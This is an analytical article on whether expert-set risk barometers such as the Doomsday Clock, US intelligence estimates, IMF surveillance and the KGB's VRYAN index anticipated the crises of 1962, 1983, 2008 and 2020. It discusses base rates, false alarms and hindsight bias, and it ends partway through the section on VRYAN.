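# Did expert-set risk barometers anticipate the crises they were meant to track?

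## What a risk barometer is and how to check one afterwards

A risk barometer is a regularly published assessment of how large a danger is, or how ready the world is for it, based wholly or partly on expert judgment. Scientists, intelligence agencies, financial institutions and public health bodies have issued them since the 1940s. The assessment may be a clock time, a score, a rank, a probability, an alert level or the headline judgment of a document. Unlike an ordinary opinion, it comes from a fixed procedure, such as a board vote, a scored questionnaire or negotiation between agencies over an agreed text. This is usually called structured expert judgment.

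Experts published or circulated barometer readings before four crises: the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the nuclear war scare of 1983, the financial crisis of 2008 and the COVID-19 pandemic of 2020. Anyone can now compare those readings with what happened, but a fair comparison takes some preparation because the barometers differ in kind and four crises are a very small sample.

### Kinds of barometer, and what they measure

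One example of each kind:

- Symbolic clock: the Doomsday Clock, which stands at 85 seconds to midnight in 2026, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*.
- Formal estimate: a National Intelligence Estimate, the agreed written judgment of the US intelligence agencies on a question such as Soviet intentions.
- Institutional surveillance: the International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors the world economy and its member countries and alerts governments to risks.
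- Preparedness index: the Global Health Security Index scores countries on their capacity to handle an epidemic.
- Numerical survey: a questionnaire asks economists for the probability of a recession within a year.

Much of the argument over whether a barometer "failed" arises because people judge it on something its publishers never claimed to measure. Long-run danger is the chance of catastrophe over years or decades if current conditions continue, while imminent danger is the chance over the coming days or months. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, the editors of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wrote, "We do not advise Americans that doomsday is near", but insisted that Americans had reason for deep alarm. The Bulletin still describes the Doomsday Clock as "not a forecasting tool" and compares its work to a doctor's diagnosis. An interviewee in The New Republic's *What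 Even Is The Doomsday Clock?* called the number "frankly arbitrary", the point where a long discussion among experts happens to converge. The Clock can therefore stay unchanged through a two-week crisis and still be consistent with its stated purpose.

Vulnerability is a different quantity again. In *Anticipating the Next Crisis*, the IMF economists Ghosh, Ostry and Tamirisa (2009) split a financial crisis into an underlying weakness, such as a credit bubble or heavy borrowing in foreign currency, and a trigger. The trigger can be almost anything, from political turmoil to the collapse of one part of the mortgage market. They conclude that unpredictable triggers make crises unpredictable too, and that warning systems should mostly look for the weaknesses without which a crisis is unlikely.

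Finally, readiness is the capacity to cope with an event if it happens. It doesn't indicate how likely the event is, so a country can be well prepared for an epidemic that never comes.

### Five questions to ask of any reading

The same questions apply to all four crises, whatever the barometer.

1. Did the reading rise beforehand? A reading that has been high for twenty years does not distinguish the twenty-first. The question is much easier to settle if the publishers fixed a threshold in advance, a level at which the reading counts as a warning. Otherwise almost any wobble will look like one later.

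2. Did it name the mechanism? Plenty of commentators noticed the rise in US house prices before 2008. As Ghosh and colleagues point out, there was less appreciation of how "shadow banks", lightly regulated and heavily indebted firms outside ordinary banking, could turn a fairly small problem in subprime mortgages into a worldwide crisis. Without that link, governments had little reason to make banks hold more capital.

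3. Did it come in time? This depends on the remedy. Contingency plans may need weeks, while financial reform needs years. Bussière (2013), in *In Defense of Early Warning Signals*, warns against relying on the mood of the markets for this reason: once traders believe that a crisis is coming, it is probably too late to avoid it.

4. Did it reach those who could act? *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which models warning with Pearl Harbor as its test case, assumes that messages from individual analysts must pass through multiple layers of review before they reach decision-makers. Each layer is there to filter out noise, and each is also a place where a true warning can stop.

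5. Did they act? Preventive measures cost money and popularity now, for benefits that come later and that voters may never notice. Bussière adds that elections tend to delay such reforms.

A barometer can pass the early questions and still do no good. Failure on the last question reflects more on governments than on the experts, but the question belongs in the test because a warning that prompted no action is easier to judge than one that did.

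The Pearl Harbor model produces alerts only for crises that its builders have already imagined. A questionnaire presumably has the same limit, because respondents don't assign probabilities to events that are not on the form.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A warning followed by a crisis is a hit, a crisis without a warning is a miss, and a warning without a crisis is a false alarm. Holopainen and Sarlin (2015), in *Toward robust early-warning models*, call the absence of both "correct silence" and put all four outcomes in a two-by-two table.

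Suppose that a crisis occurs in 2% of years, that a barometer gives warning before 80% of crises, and that it also gives warning in 20% of calm years. Over 1,000 years the table would look like this:

| | Crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Warning | 16 hits | 196 false alarms | 212 |
| No warning | 4 misses | 784 correct silences | 788 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 212 warnings, 16 precede a crisis, so the chance of a crisis after a warning is about 7.5%. Most people guess far higher because they hear "80%" and forget the base rate, which is the 2% of years in which a crisis happens. The barometer is still informative, since a warning nearly quadruples the risk and the absence of one cuts it to 4/788, or about 0.5%. But a single warning doesn't make a crisis probable. The "20% false alarms" figure is the share of calm years that get a warning, while more than 92%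 of all warnings are false alarms.

These figures are plausible. Holopainen and Sarlin's data contain 15 systemic banking crises in 15 European countries between 1976 and 2014, or roughly 2.6% per country per year. In *Predicting Macroeconomic and Macrofinancial Stress in Low-Income Countries* (2020), Weisfeld, de Carvalho Filho and other IMF staff tested statistical models on several kinds of crisis. Their model for balance-of-payments crises, in which a country runs short of foreign currency, missed 25% of cases and gave false alarms 39% of the time. For bouts of high inflation, both rates were about 15%. The model for banking crises missed 14% and gave false alarms 25% of the time, but it was tested on the same data used to build it, which makes it look more accurate than it is. Even if both error rates were 15%, a warning would mean only about a 10% chance of crisis when the base rate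 is 2%.

Comparable figures for human judgment are scarce. Bussière observes that expert judgments are rarely evaluated as thoroughly as models, which biases the comparison against the models. *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2004) is a partial exception. It examined currency-crisis models that IMF staff had tracked since 1999. One long-horizon model did well compared with guesswork, rating agencies and private analysts' risk scores. Two short-horizon private-sector models generally did poorly.

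How good is the barometer in the table? It is right in 800 years out of 1,000. A barometer that never gave a warning would be right in 980. Plain accuracy therefore rewards saying nothing, and Holopainen and Sarlin replace it with a loss that a policymaker would want to minimize:

Loss = μ × T₁ × P₁ + (1 − μ) × T₂ × P₂

Here T₁ is the share of crises missed, T₂ is the share of calm periods with a false alarm, and P₁ and P₂ are the base rates of crisis and calm. The weight μ, between 0 and 1, is how much the policymaker minds a miss compared with a false alarm. A model is useful only if its loss is lower than the loss from either always warning or never warning.

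In the example, switching from permanent silence to the barometer adds 16 hits and 196 false alarms. The switch is worthwhile for anyone who thinks a missed crisis is more than 12.25 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is more than 196 times as bad, permanent alarm is better still, because it avoids the last 4 misses in exchange for 784 more false alarms. Many people would accept that ratio for nuclear war, so keeping a barometer permanently on alarm is not obviously irrational, although the formula leaves out the fact that people stop listening to constant alarms.

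Choosing a threshold involves the same trade-off. *ASRI* (2026) presents a risk index for cryptocurrency markets and tests it on four crises. With the threshold at 60, the index gave an alert in the 30 days before three of them, but only 17.4% of its alert days counted as correct. With the threshold at 70, it caught only two. It missed the collapse of the Terra and Luna tokens at every threshold tried.

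With so few crises, any success could easily be luck. If a barometer reads "high" in 30% of years, picked at random, the chance that it is high before both of two crises is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. With ten such barometers, each independent of the others, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, about 61%. Articles written afterwards will tend to feature a barometer that succeeded, even if it did so by luck.

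### Why the verdict stays uncertain

Hindsight affects which years people examine, as well as making the past look obvious. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) demonstrated this selection effect with simulated animal populations in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*. They held every parameter constant, so nothing was pushing the populations toward collapse, but 266 collapsed anyway by chance. For the stretch just before each collapse, they computed two popular warning signals, variance and autocorrelation (how closely each value resembles the one before). In many of these stretches, the signals showed a stronger upward trend than in the runs as a whole. A historian who had only the collapsed cases would have concluded that the signals work, although there had been no deterioration to detect.

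A prosecutor commits the fallacy in their title by treating the small chance that an innocent person would match the evidence as the chance that the matching defendant is innocent. Anyone who reads the 80% in the example above as the chance of crisis makes the same mistake. The fallacy also matters for the choice of 1962, 1983, 2008 and 2020, which are on the list because something went wrong. Those years can show that a barometer missed a crisis, but not how often it was high when nothing happened, so the check has to include quiet years too.

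Hindsight also affects the design of new instruments. According to *Can Leading Indicators Assess Country Vulnerability?*, readers of the early-warning literature have often had the impression that each generation of models explains only the preceding wave of crises. A backcast, which runs a newer method on the data available before a past crisis, is open to the same suspicion because its designer already knows the outcome. Bussière ran a stricter test. He applied a currency-crisis model published in 1999, with its coefficients unchanged, to the last months of 2008. In general, the countries it marked as vulnerable came under the most pressure, but it badly underestimated the trouble in Malaysia and overestimated it in Turkey and Hungary.

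Near misses are also hard to score. In 1995 the Russian military mistook a US-Norwegian scientific rocket for a nuclear missile, and President Boris Yeltsin had to decide whether to launch an attack on the United States. He decided not to, but that outcome doesn't show whether the chance of an attack was one in ten or one in ten thousand. Whether a calm barometer reading that month was a miss or correct depends on that chance. The crises of 1962 and 1983 pose the same problem. Before anyone can score a barometer against them, someone has to estimate how dangerous they were, usually from archives and memoirs, and that estimate is itself expert judgment. False alarms are hard to identify too. *ASRI* suggests that some of its "false positives" may reflect real fragility that happened not to turn into a crisis.

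A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. Bussière calls the extreme version of this the "impossibility theorem", which holds that nobody can both correctly predict a crisis and avoid it, because policymakers who believe the prediction will act on it and make it false. A warning can also help cause the event. If an official body announces that a currency is about to fall, holders may sell, and the announcement then counts as a hit even though it contributed to the fall.

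Bussière thinks both worries are overstated in practice, because governments and markets seldom take the warnings seriously enough. He also recommends making warnings conditional, by predicting a crisis unless the government takes a particular step. If the government takes that step and no crisis comes, the forecast has not failed. Prevention can explain a false alarm only if somebody acted, and even then the case may have to stay unresolved. Over time, though, successful prevention should make crises rarer and improve the warning indicators themselves. Bussière sees a hint of this in the foreign-currency reserves that countries built up in the 2000s.

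### A more lenient standard

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office, which is independent of the Fund's management, faced several of these problems when it reviewed the years before 2008. The evaluators asked whether the Fund had identified the risks and vulnerabilities that made the financial system fragile, and what it had told its members about them. They accepted at the outset that the Fund had not anticipated the crisis, its timing or its magnitude, but said this was "not the yardstick". They openly used "the benefit of hindsight", explaining that their purpose was to learn, not to assign blame.

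This is fairer than asking for a date, and it fits the view of Ghosh and colleagues that triggers are unpredictable. An institution can still fail the test. Lamdany and Wagner (2011), in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis*, the report of that evaluation, found few clear warnings. An institution could pass the identification half of the test by listing every conceivable risk every year. The warning half guards against this, provided that one judges the message as its audience would have received it, since a correct paragraph deep inside an optimistic document identifies a risk but gives little warning.

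## The Cuban missile crisis of 1962: the Doomsday Clock and the US intelligence estimate

On 14 October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba, and for the next two weeks the United States and the Soviet Union were close to war. Experts had already assessed the danger in two ways. The Doomsday Clock, printed on a magazine cover, stood at seven minutes to midnight before, during and after the crisis. In a secret estimate for the government, finished less than four weeks before the photographs were taken, the US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to base nuclear missiles in Cuba, although it was already preparing to do so.

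Nobody knows how close the crisis came to nuclear war. Hellman (2022), in *CMC at 60*, put the risk of such a crisis escalating to full-scale nuclear war above 10%, because humanity would have little chance of surviving ten of them. (The chance of surviving ten is about 35% if each carries a 10% risk, and about 11% if each carries a 20% risk.) That is one man's judgment, but a barometer of nuclear danger might be expected to register even a 1% chance of nuclear war within a fortnight.

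### Where the Clock came from

The Doomsday Clock began as a cover design for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which was turning from a newsletter into a magazine in 1947. Its co-editor Hyman Goldsmith asked the artist Martyl Langsdorf, whose husband had worked on the atomic bomb, for a cover. She first considered the symbol for uranium. According to *The Doomsday Clockwork* (Benedict, 2017), she then listened to the scientists arguing about the bomb and drew a clock to suggest that little time remained to control it. She set it at seven minutes to midnight because, she said, "it suited my eye".

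The editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, first moved the hands in 1949, to three minutes to midnight, after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. He made every later change until his death in 1973. Rabinowitch was a scientist who spoke fluent Russian and helped lead the international disarmament movement. He talked constantly with experts inside and outside governments before deciding, but the Clock in 1962 was still one man's opinion. The Bulletin's directors took over after his death, and its Science and Security Board, a group of nuclear, climate and technology experts that meets twice a year, now sets the Clock. The board also consults the Bulletin's sponsors, who included nine Nobel laureates when the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists issued its *2025 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2025).

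The Bulletin and its leaders have described what the Clock measures in different ways. The 2025 statement calls it an indicator of the world's "vulnerability" to man-made catastrophe. Benedict, who ran the Bulletin from 2005 to 2015, writes that it reflects past events and existing trends. Her successor, Rachel Bronson, described the time in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* as a judgment on whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in earlier years. But the organization's account of itself, reproduced in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Doomsday Clock* (2022), includes the sentence "We are an early-warning system". Unlike a comparison with earlier years, an early warning requires foresight, so the Bulletin cannot easily claim to provide one while declining to be judged as a forecaster.

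The hands have moved 27 times, 19 of them toward midnight:

| Period | Time to midnight, with the year of each setting |
|---|---|
| 1947–1959 | 7 minutes (1947), 3 (1949), 2 (1953) |
| 1960–1972 | 7 minutes (1960), 12 (1963), 7 (1968), 10 (1969), 12 (1972) |
| 1974–1988 | 9 minutes (1974), 7 (1980), 4 (1981), 3 (1984), 6 (1988) |
| 1990–1998 | 10 minutes (1990), 17 (1991), 14 (1995), 9 (1998) |
| 2002–2018 | 7 minutes (2002), 5 (2007), 6 (2010), 5 (2012), 3 (2015), 2½ (2017), 2 (2018) |
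| 2020–2026 | 100 seconds (2020), 90 (2023), 89 (2025), 85 (2026) |

### Why the hands did not move in October 1962

The Doomsday Clock failed the simplest test of anticipation, because it did not move closer to midnight before the missile crisis. Its last change before the crisis was in 1960, when Rabinowitch moved the hands back from two minutes to midnight to seven. The next change, in 1963, moved them back again, to twelve minutes.

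The Bulletin has offered several explanations. Benedict's is that too little was known at the time about the standoff or how it would end. This has some merit. Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, argued against starting a war during the crisis, and UnHerd's *It's time for the doom mongers to clock off* (2020), an essay otherwise hostile to the Clock, concedes that the Bulletin could not have known about him. But the unknown facts meant the crisis was more dangerous than it looked. Not knowing them might explain why Rabinowitch could not choose between four minutes and one, but it doesn't explain why seven was the right setting.

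At least one person writing for the Bulletin thought he knew enough to judge the danger. The Atomic Photographers Guild reprints the opening of a guest editorial that Harrison Brown began on 24 October. Brown thought that a wrong decision by the next day might start an all-out nuclear war, and that the editorial might never appear. "Midnight is upon us," he wrote, but the Clock still stood at seven minutes to midnight when the editorial was published.

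A second explanation is that the crisis was too short. In 1962 Rabinowitch could change the time whenever he liked, but he couldn't print a new cover in a fortnight. The Bulletin's first editorials on the crisis ran between December 1962 and February 1963, so any change of the hands would have reached readers after the danger had passed. UnHerd's version of this explanation, that the Bulletin adjusts the hands only twice a year, is an anachronism, because the twice-yearly meetings began after Rabinowitch's time.

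The Bulletin's remaining argument is that the world was becoming safer by the time it considered the Clock. Bronson told The Brussels Times in *'Real and palpable fear'* that everyone had been "so terrorised" that real arms control negotiations were beginning by then. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line, and in 1963 they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which outlawed all nuclear tests except those underground. This is a respectable reason to move the hands back if the Clock measures long-run danger. Oddly, though, it means that the Clock recorded only the improvement that followed the worst nuclear crisis of the Cold War, and not the crisis itself. The Spectator's *What's moved the Doomsday Clock the most?* (2023) joked that 1962 had apparently been a time of optimism.

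The record doesn't support the claim that the Clock follows trends and ignores events. A single Soviet test moved it by four minutes in 1949, and a single treaty moved it by five in 1963. In its timeline, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists writes that for decades the hands moved according to whether "events" pushed humanity toward nuclear apocalypse or away from it. A better argument is that tests and treaties leave something lasting behind, such as a new arsenal or a new rule, while a crisis that ends peacefully may not. That would be a coherent policy, but the timeline's account of the 1995 move toward midnight opens with the Norwegian rocket scare, a near miss that was over within minutes.

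If the Clock measures vulnerability, it moved the wrong way between the 1950s and the 1960s. Airminded's *Five to* (2007), a critical blog post, points out that the Soviet Union had very few strategic warheads when the hands stood at two or three minutes to midnight in the 1950s. A serious two-way nuclear war became possible only in the 1960s, yet the Clock makes that period look like the sanest before the early 1990s.

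Rabinowitch made the 1960 change because the superpowers had avoided a direct clash in regional conflicts such as the Suez crisis of 1956, and because their scientists had begun to meet and work on joint projects. He treated past restraint as evidence of future restraint. The US intelligence agencies made the same inference two years later, with far more information and a far more elaborate procedure.

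### The estimate of 19 September

On 1 August, the US intelligence agencies approved a general estimate on Cuba, their first that summer. In the text quoted by a later CIA review, they judged that the Soviet Union was becoming "ever more deeply committed" to Fidel Castro's government, but that the Soviet bloc was unlikely to station combat units on the island. Soviet arms deliveries then rose steeply, and the agencies prepared Special National Intelligence Estimate 85-3-62. Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA office responsible for it, later described the pace of their work as faster than routine but far from a crash effort.

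The CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962) sets out five conclusions:

- A. The Soviets valued Cuba mainly for political advantage. The main purpose of the buildup was to strengthen Castro against a feared American attempt to overthrow him. Moscow evidently recognized that an offensive base might provoke the very intervention it wanted to deter.
- B. The deliveries were substantially improving Cuba's air and coastal defenses.
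- C. The Soviets might be tempted to add weapons of a more "offensive" character, such as light bombers, submarines and more short-range missiles.
- D. Medium- and intermediate-range ballistic missiles in Cuba would bring the Soviets considerable military advantage, as would a submarine base, which was the likelier of the two. Either step would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and would show a far greater willingness to run risks.
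- E. If the Soviets were clearly building an offensive base, most Latin American governments would expect the United States to eliminate it.

This judgment was much easier to prove wrong than any clock time. The agencies named the actual danger, down to the class of missile, and argued that it was unlikely, so anyone could check their judgment against events a month later. But they left the probability vague. None of the five conclusions contains a number, and the warning in D is phrased as a remark about Soviet habits. Kent recalled the wording elsewhere in the document as "highly unlikely", which could mean one chance in five or one in fifty.

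### McCone's dissent

The CIA's own director, John McCone, disagreed. On 10 August he told a special group of the National Security Council that the Soviets would take the risk of installing offensive missiles. He is usually reported to have reasoned that the new anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba made most sense as protection for something more valuable. Smith (2007) notes in *The Perils of Analysis* that McCone kept to this view even though Kent and Ray Cline, the CIA's head of analysis, opposed it and the first aerial photographs showed no offensive missiles.

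McCone was away while his agencies wrote the estimate. According to CIA records, he was on honeymoon in France from 23 August to 23 September, and his deputy, General Marshall Carter, was in charge. McCone kept in touch by cable. The US State Department's *September 1962*, a list of that month's documents, includes a message from him on 11 September about Soviet motives for installing medium-range missiles in Cuba. The estimate's five conclusions do not mention that the head of US intelligence thought they were wrong.

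McCone's being right is weak evidence of skill, because it was one correct call by one official. Smith cites memoirs by participants who found McCone's arguments unconvincing, and a scholarly study that finds no general lesson in his being right. It is more troubling that the estimate's conclusions left out his view. Kent listed identifying dissent among the purposes of the estimating procedure, which put a draft through eight or more stages of review. Policymakers who saw that the agencies and their director disagreed would have known that the question was open, whichever side they favored.

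### How far Kent's defense holds

In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, a classified article for CIA colleagues, Kent (1964) admitted that "we came down on the wrong side" but defended how his office reached that conclusion. His defense is convincing about the evidence but not about the reasoning.

On the evidence, Kent's case is strong, because an analyst who had read everything available on 19 September could not have shown that the missiles were coming. Human observers had supplied more than a thousand scraps of information about Cuba in the six months before 14 October. The CIA's inspector general later found eight that one could relate to offensive missiles. Kent thought that only two or three of those should have made anyone stop and think, and none of these had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs also kept proving the ground observers wrong. The Soviets worked hard to mislead, too.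 They named the operation Anadyr, after a town in the far northeast of Siberia, hid the destination from their own units and issued some of them winter clothing (Heitchue, 2022).

Kent's office therefore relied on precedent. Soviet leaders had been careful in earlier confrontations, and Moscow must have known that Americans were furious about a communist Cuba. So the pattern of Soviet policy, as Kent put it, "shouted out its negative". This argument from the base rate was a reasonable starting point, and events that analysts rightly call highly unlikely still happen now and then. Kent claimed that formal estimates had been right in hundreds of other cases, but he gave no tally of the failures, so readers of his article couldn't tell whether "highly unlikely" events happened about as rarely as they should.

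The reasoning went wrong at the next step, where Kent's office assumed that the Soviets understood the American mood and would see the missiles as too dangerous. Smith finds no sign that anyone tested this assumption. In his view, Kent in effect modeled a Soviet leader as a Western rational actor. Khrushchev was worried about an American invasion, and he got around the objection in conclusion A by calculating that once the missiles were operational, the United States would not dare to act, even after discovering them.

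The analysts already believed that the Soviets wanted to deter an attack on Castro and that long-range missiles would be militarily valuable. Kent concedes that they "did not go on to argue" that Moscow might see missiles as an even stronger deterrent, though they needed no further reports to do so. They were largely right about the Soviet motive, which supported the conclusion they rejected.

His best-known line is that they missed the decision "because we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He took some comfort in the outcome, thinking that events had in a way validated the misestimate because the United States reacted as his office had expected. But it isn't obvious that the gamble was simply a mistake. Khrushchev had to withdraw the missiles, but he gained an American undertaking not to invade Cuba, which is close to what conclusion A said he wanted. Even if the gamble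 was a blunder, a warning system that works only when adversaries act sensibly will fail in the cases where warning matters most.

Kent also replied that an estimator who reports the worst an enemy could do will either bore policymakers by crying wolf or frighten them into a bad decision. That risk is real, and false alarms from any barometer carry it too. But Kent wrote as if an estimator could only make a firm call, give a useless list of possibilities or cause a worst-case panic. His office could have kept "unlikely" and added that the judgment rested on an untested assumption about Soviet thinking, that photography could not yet settle the matter, and that the director disagreed. Smith reports that since at least the mid-1990s senior policymakers have increasingly demanded this kind of treatment, including coverage of improbable outcomes that would have a high impact.

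Better reports came in between 19 September and 14 October, and a photograph showed crated Soviet bombers on the deck of a ship bound for Cuba, but Kent's office did not revise the estimate. Its rule was to reopen an estimate only for firm evidence of a significant departure from what it had said, and the new material was already going to policymakers as daily intelligence. Kent thought an honest revision would have softened "highly unlikely" and flagged a new uncertainty, but would not have spurred anyone to act. He may have been right, though a revision might still have helped those who wanted more reconnaissance. Evidence was missing partly because officials had restricted flights over the island in September, fearing that Cuba's anti-aircraft missiles would shoot down a spy plane.

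Official opinion afterwards was mostly against Kent. In February 1963, the president's advisory board on foreign intelligence criticized the agencies' work before the photographs and praised their work after them. The introduction to the CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, a collection in his honor, calls the estimate one of the greatest "blunders" of its kind in the history of US intelligence. But Russell Jack Smith, who later headed CIA analysis, agreed with Kent that the analysis had not failed.

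### The Clock since 2020

The Bulletin's excuses for not moving the Clock during the 1962 crisis were a lack of information and a lack of time. The Clock's more recent history shows how its keepers set it when they have both.

In January 2020 the board moved the hands from two minutes to 100 seconds before midnight, then the closest they had ever been. COVID-19 was already spreading in China, and within two months it was a global emergency. The board's reasons for the move were nuclear war and climate change, made worse by online information warfare. They did not include a new virus, so it would be careless to count the move as a prediction of the pandemic. When the board left the hands at 100 seconds in January 2022, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *At doom's doorstep* (2022) did list the weak worldwide response to COVID-19 among the reasons.

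The 2022 statement came out five weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. To its credit, the board had named Ukraine as a potential flashpoint, but the Clock's hands had not moved for two years. After the invasion, the board had plenty of information and didn't wait for its regular session. Interfax reported on 2 March, in *Doomsday Clock keepers to meet this week to discuss Ukraine situation*, that it would meet within days. On 7 March, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Bulletin Science and Security Board condemns Russian invasion of Ukraine* (2022), the members wrote that the war had brought a "nightmare scenario to life", with President Vladimir Putin threatening first use of nuclear weapons, but they did not move the Clock.

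Bronson's explanation in The Walrus was that the Bulletin reserves the right to move the hands at any time, but had already factored the rising tensions into its previous decision. This is reasonable, since a good forecast shouldn't jump when the predicted event happens, but it fits badly with the board's decision in January 2023 to move the hands to 90 seconds, largely because of the same war. That move may reflect what the board had learned from eleven months of fighting, but it came too late to warn of the war.

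The board moved the Clock to 89 seconds to midnight in January 2025 and to 85 in January 2026, where it still stood in September 2026. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) cites, among the nuclear reasons for the latest move, a conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 that lasted 88 hours before a ceasefire. Like the Cuban missile crisis, this was a short confrontation between nuclear powers that ended without catastrophe, but this time the board counted it toward midnight. The difference seems to be the aftermath. The superpowers were signing treaties in 1963, while the 2026 statement describes an almost complete absence of communication between nuclear adversaries on strategic stability. On this reading the Clock is fairly consistent, but it reflects what diplomats did in the months after a crisis, so it can't help anyone during one.

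### What the critics object to

The most basic complaint about the Clock is that it has no scale. It has been set to seven minutes to midnight five times: in 1947 because the artist, Langsdorf, thought it looked right, in 1960 because relations were improving, and in 1968, 1980 and 2002 because they were getting worse. Nobody has published a rule for how much danger a minute represents. In 1991 the directors wanted to celebrate the end of the Cold War by setting the Clock to 17 minutes, which was outside the part of the dial Langsdorf had drawn. Closer to midnight, the board is running out of room and now moves the Clock by seconds instead of minutes. In 2025 it had to explain that a move of a single second indicated extreme danger.

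Bronson answers that the time has always been set by judgment rather than calculation. That candid answer would be enough if the Bulletin only compared each year with the one before. But in 2020 the board announced that the international security situation was more dangerous than it had ever been, "even at the height of the Cold War". That comparison includes 1962, so it requires a scale that stays consistent across sixty years. Bronson acknowledged to The Brussels Times that degrees of danger are hard to compare.

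Critics also object that the Clock mixes dangers. The board added climate change in 2007, along with hazards from the life sciences and other new technologies, and it now considers AI too. A nuclear war could kill millions in an afternoon, while climate change does its damage over decades, and one number can't show which of them has changed. Benedict replies that the dangers are intertwined, since more nuclear power might cut carbon emissions but spread bomb material, and a shortage of fresh water could lead to war. She writes that asking which is worse is like debating in a burning house whether to die from smoke or a falling timber. But the difference matters a good deal to anyone deciding which precautions to take. The board's written statements are more useful than the Clock's time because they treat the dangers separately. Settings from before and after the 2007 change also don't measure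 the same thing.

The Bulletin also faces a charge of advocacy. AP's *Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushes 'Doomsday Clock' to 90 seconds to midnight* describes it as "a science-oriented advocacy group", and the Bulletin's own promise to its readers includes the words "We move people to action". Benedict answers that human survival is not a partisan cause, and that the hands have moved away from midnight almost as often as toward it. When she wrote that in 2017, they had moved away 8 times and toward 14 times, so "almost" is an overstatement. Her point about partisanship is better supported, because six of the eight moves away came under Republican presidents. A tendency to alarm is harder to rule out. Since 2010 the board has moved the hands eight times, always toward midnight, and an organization that exists to rouse people has little reason to tell them to relax. However, Bronson says that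 the agreements on Iran and climate had given the board hope of moving the Clock back in 2017, until Donald Trump was elected.

Benedict answers the obvious taunt, that the world has not blown itself up, by saying that leaders have so far heeded warnings and negotiated. They did negotiate in 1963, but by Bronson's own account the terror of the previous October moved them to do so. The Clock had stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout that month.

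## The war scare of 1983: a Soviet computer index and two American estimates

Two episodes in the autumn of 1983 alarmed people mainly in retrospect. On 26 September, a Soviet satellite system reported a mass launch of American nuclear missiles. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, decided at once that it was a false alarm, and the General Staff accepted his judgment. Six weeks later, from 7 to 11 November, NATO held Able Archer 83, its annual rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert during the exercise, and historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders feared it was cover for a real attack.

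Relations were already very bad. On 1 September, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner carrying 269 people, and the United States was about to station new missiles in Western Europe. The Soviets calculated that one type, the Pershing II, could reach Moscow in about eight minutes. But there was no public standoff like the one over Cuba, so observers outside government could judge only the general tension. Experts inside the two governments had more information. The KGB, the Soviet security service, ran a computer index of the balance of power, and in 1984 the US intelligence agencies wrote two formal estimates of Soviet intentions.

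### The Clock at four minutes, then three

In January 1984, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved the Doomsday Clock to three minutes to midnight from four, where it had stood since 1981. Its statement cited an accelerating arms race and an "almost complete breakdown of communication between the superpowers", both already public knowledge (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1984). The editors could not have taken the two autumn episodes into account. The historian Simon Miles writes in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that the public first heard of Able Archer as a near-disaster in 1988, and his sources for Petrov's alarm include a Soviet commander's 1993 memoir.

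The Clock did better here than in 1962. Its hands moved toward midnight in 1980 and again in 1981, before the worst of the tension, and a breakdown of communication is close to what might lead one side to mistake an exercise for an attack. However, the reading had not changed for almost three years, so it could not show that November 1983 was more dangerous than the November before.

Accounts also differ on the Bulletin's reasons for the 1981 move, which makes it hard to check whether the Bulletin identified the right mechanism. The 1984 statement attributes the move to new weapons designed to fight a nuclear war rather than deter one. A later VOA chronology connects it with the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the American boycott of the Moscow Olympics.

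### How the KGB's index worked

The Soviet index was the Clock's opposite in most respects: secret, numerical and equipped with fixed thresholds. The fullest account of it is in the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by a panel that advised the White House on intelligence. Officials released it in 2015 with many passages blacked out. The model's name, VRYAN, was an acronym from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". As the board describes it, the index worked like this:

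1. KGB analysts started from the premise that if the United States ever gained decisive overall superiority, it might launch a surprise attack. They therefore set out to measure how far behind the Soviet Union was.
2. Military and economic specialists built a database of some 40,000 weighted elements. They reportedly chose military, political and economic factors that the Soviets considered decisive in the Second World War.
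3. A KGB unit of about 200 people fed in new data. State planners contributed secret figures on the budget, the labor pool, natural resources and currency reserves.
4. The program fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power on the same scale. The specialists thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60, though they preferred a margin of 70. Below 40, they would consider it dangerously inferior.
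5. The KGB reported the results to the Politburo, the committee that ruled the country, once a month. If the rating fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security.

The KGB put the model into service in 1979. Some of its officers expected technological progress to raise the Soviet score, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45. In one partly blacked-out passage, the board mentions a Soviet preemptive attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40. The source of that claim is unclear, and the board found no evidence that the Politburo ever made contingency plans based on the index.

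VRYAN had a defined scale, a regular timetable and a threshold fixed in advance, all of which the Clock lacks. But the index measured relative power, and using it to warn of war meant assuming that Soviet weakness would lead to an American attack on the Soviet Union. None of the 40,000 elements could test that assumption. A poor year for the Soviet economy could have lowered the score even if nobody in Washington was considering war. The specialists also had no past attacks of this kind against which to check the threshold of 40. A score of 45 was already well below the safe level of 60, yet the board's account does not explain what leaders were supposed to do when the score was between 40 and 60.

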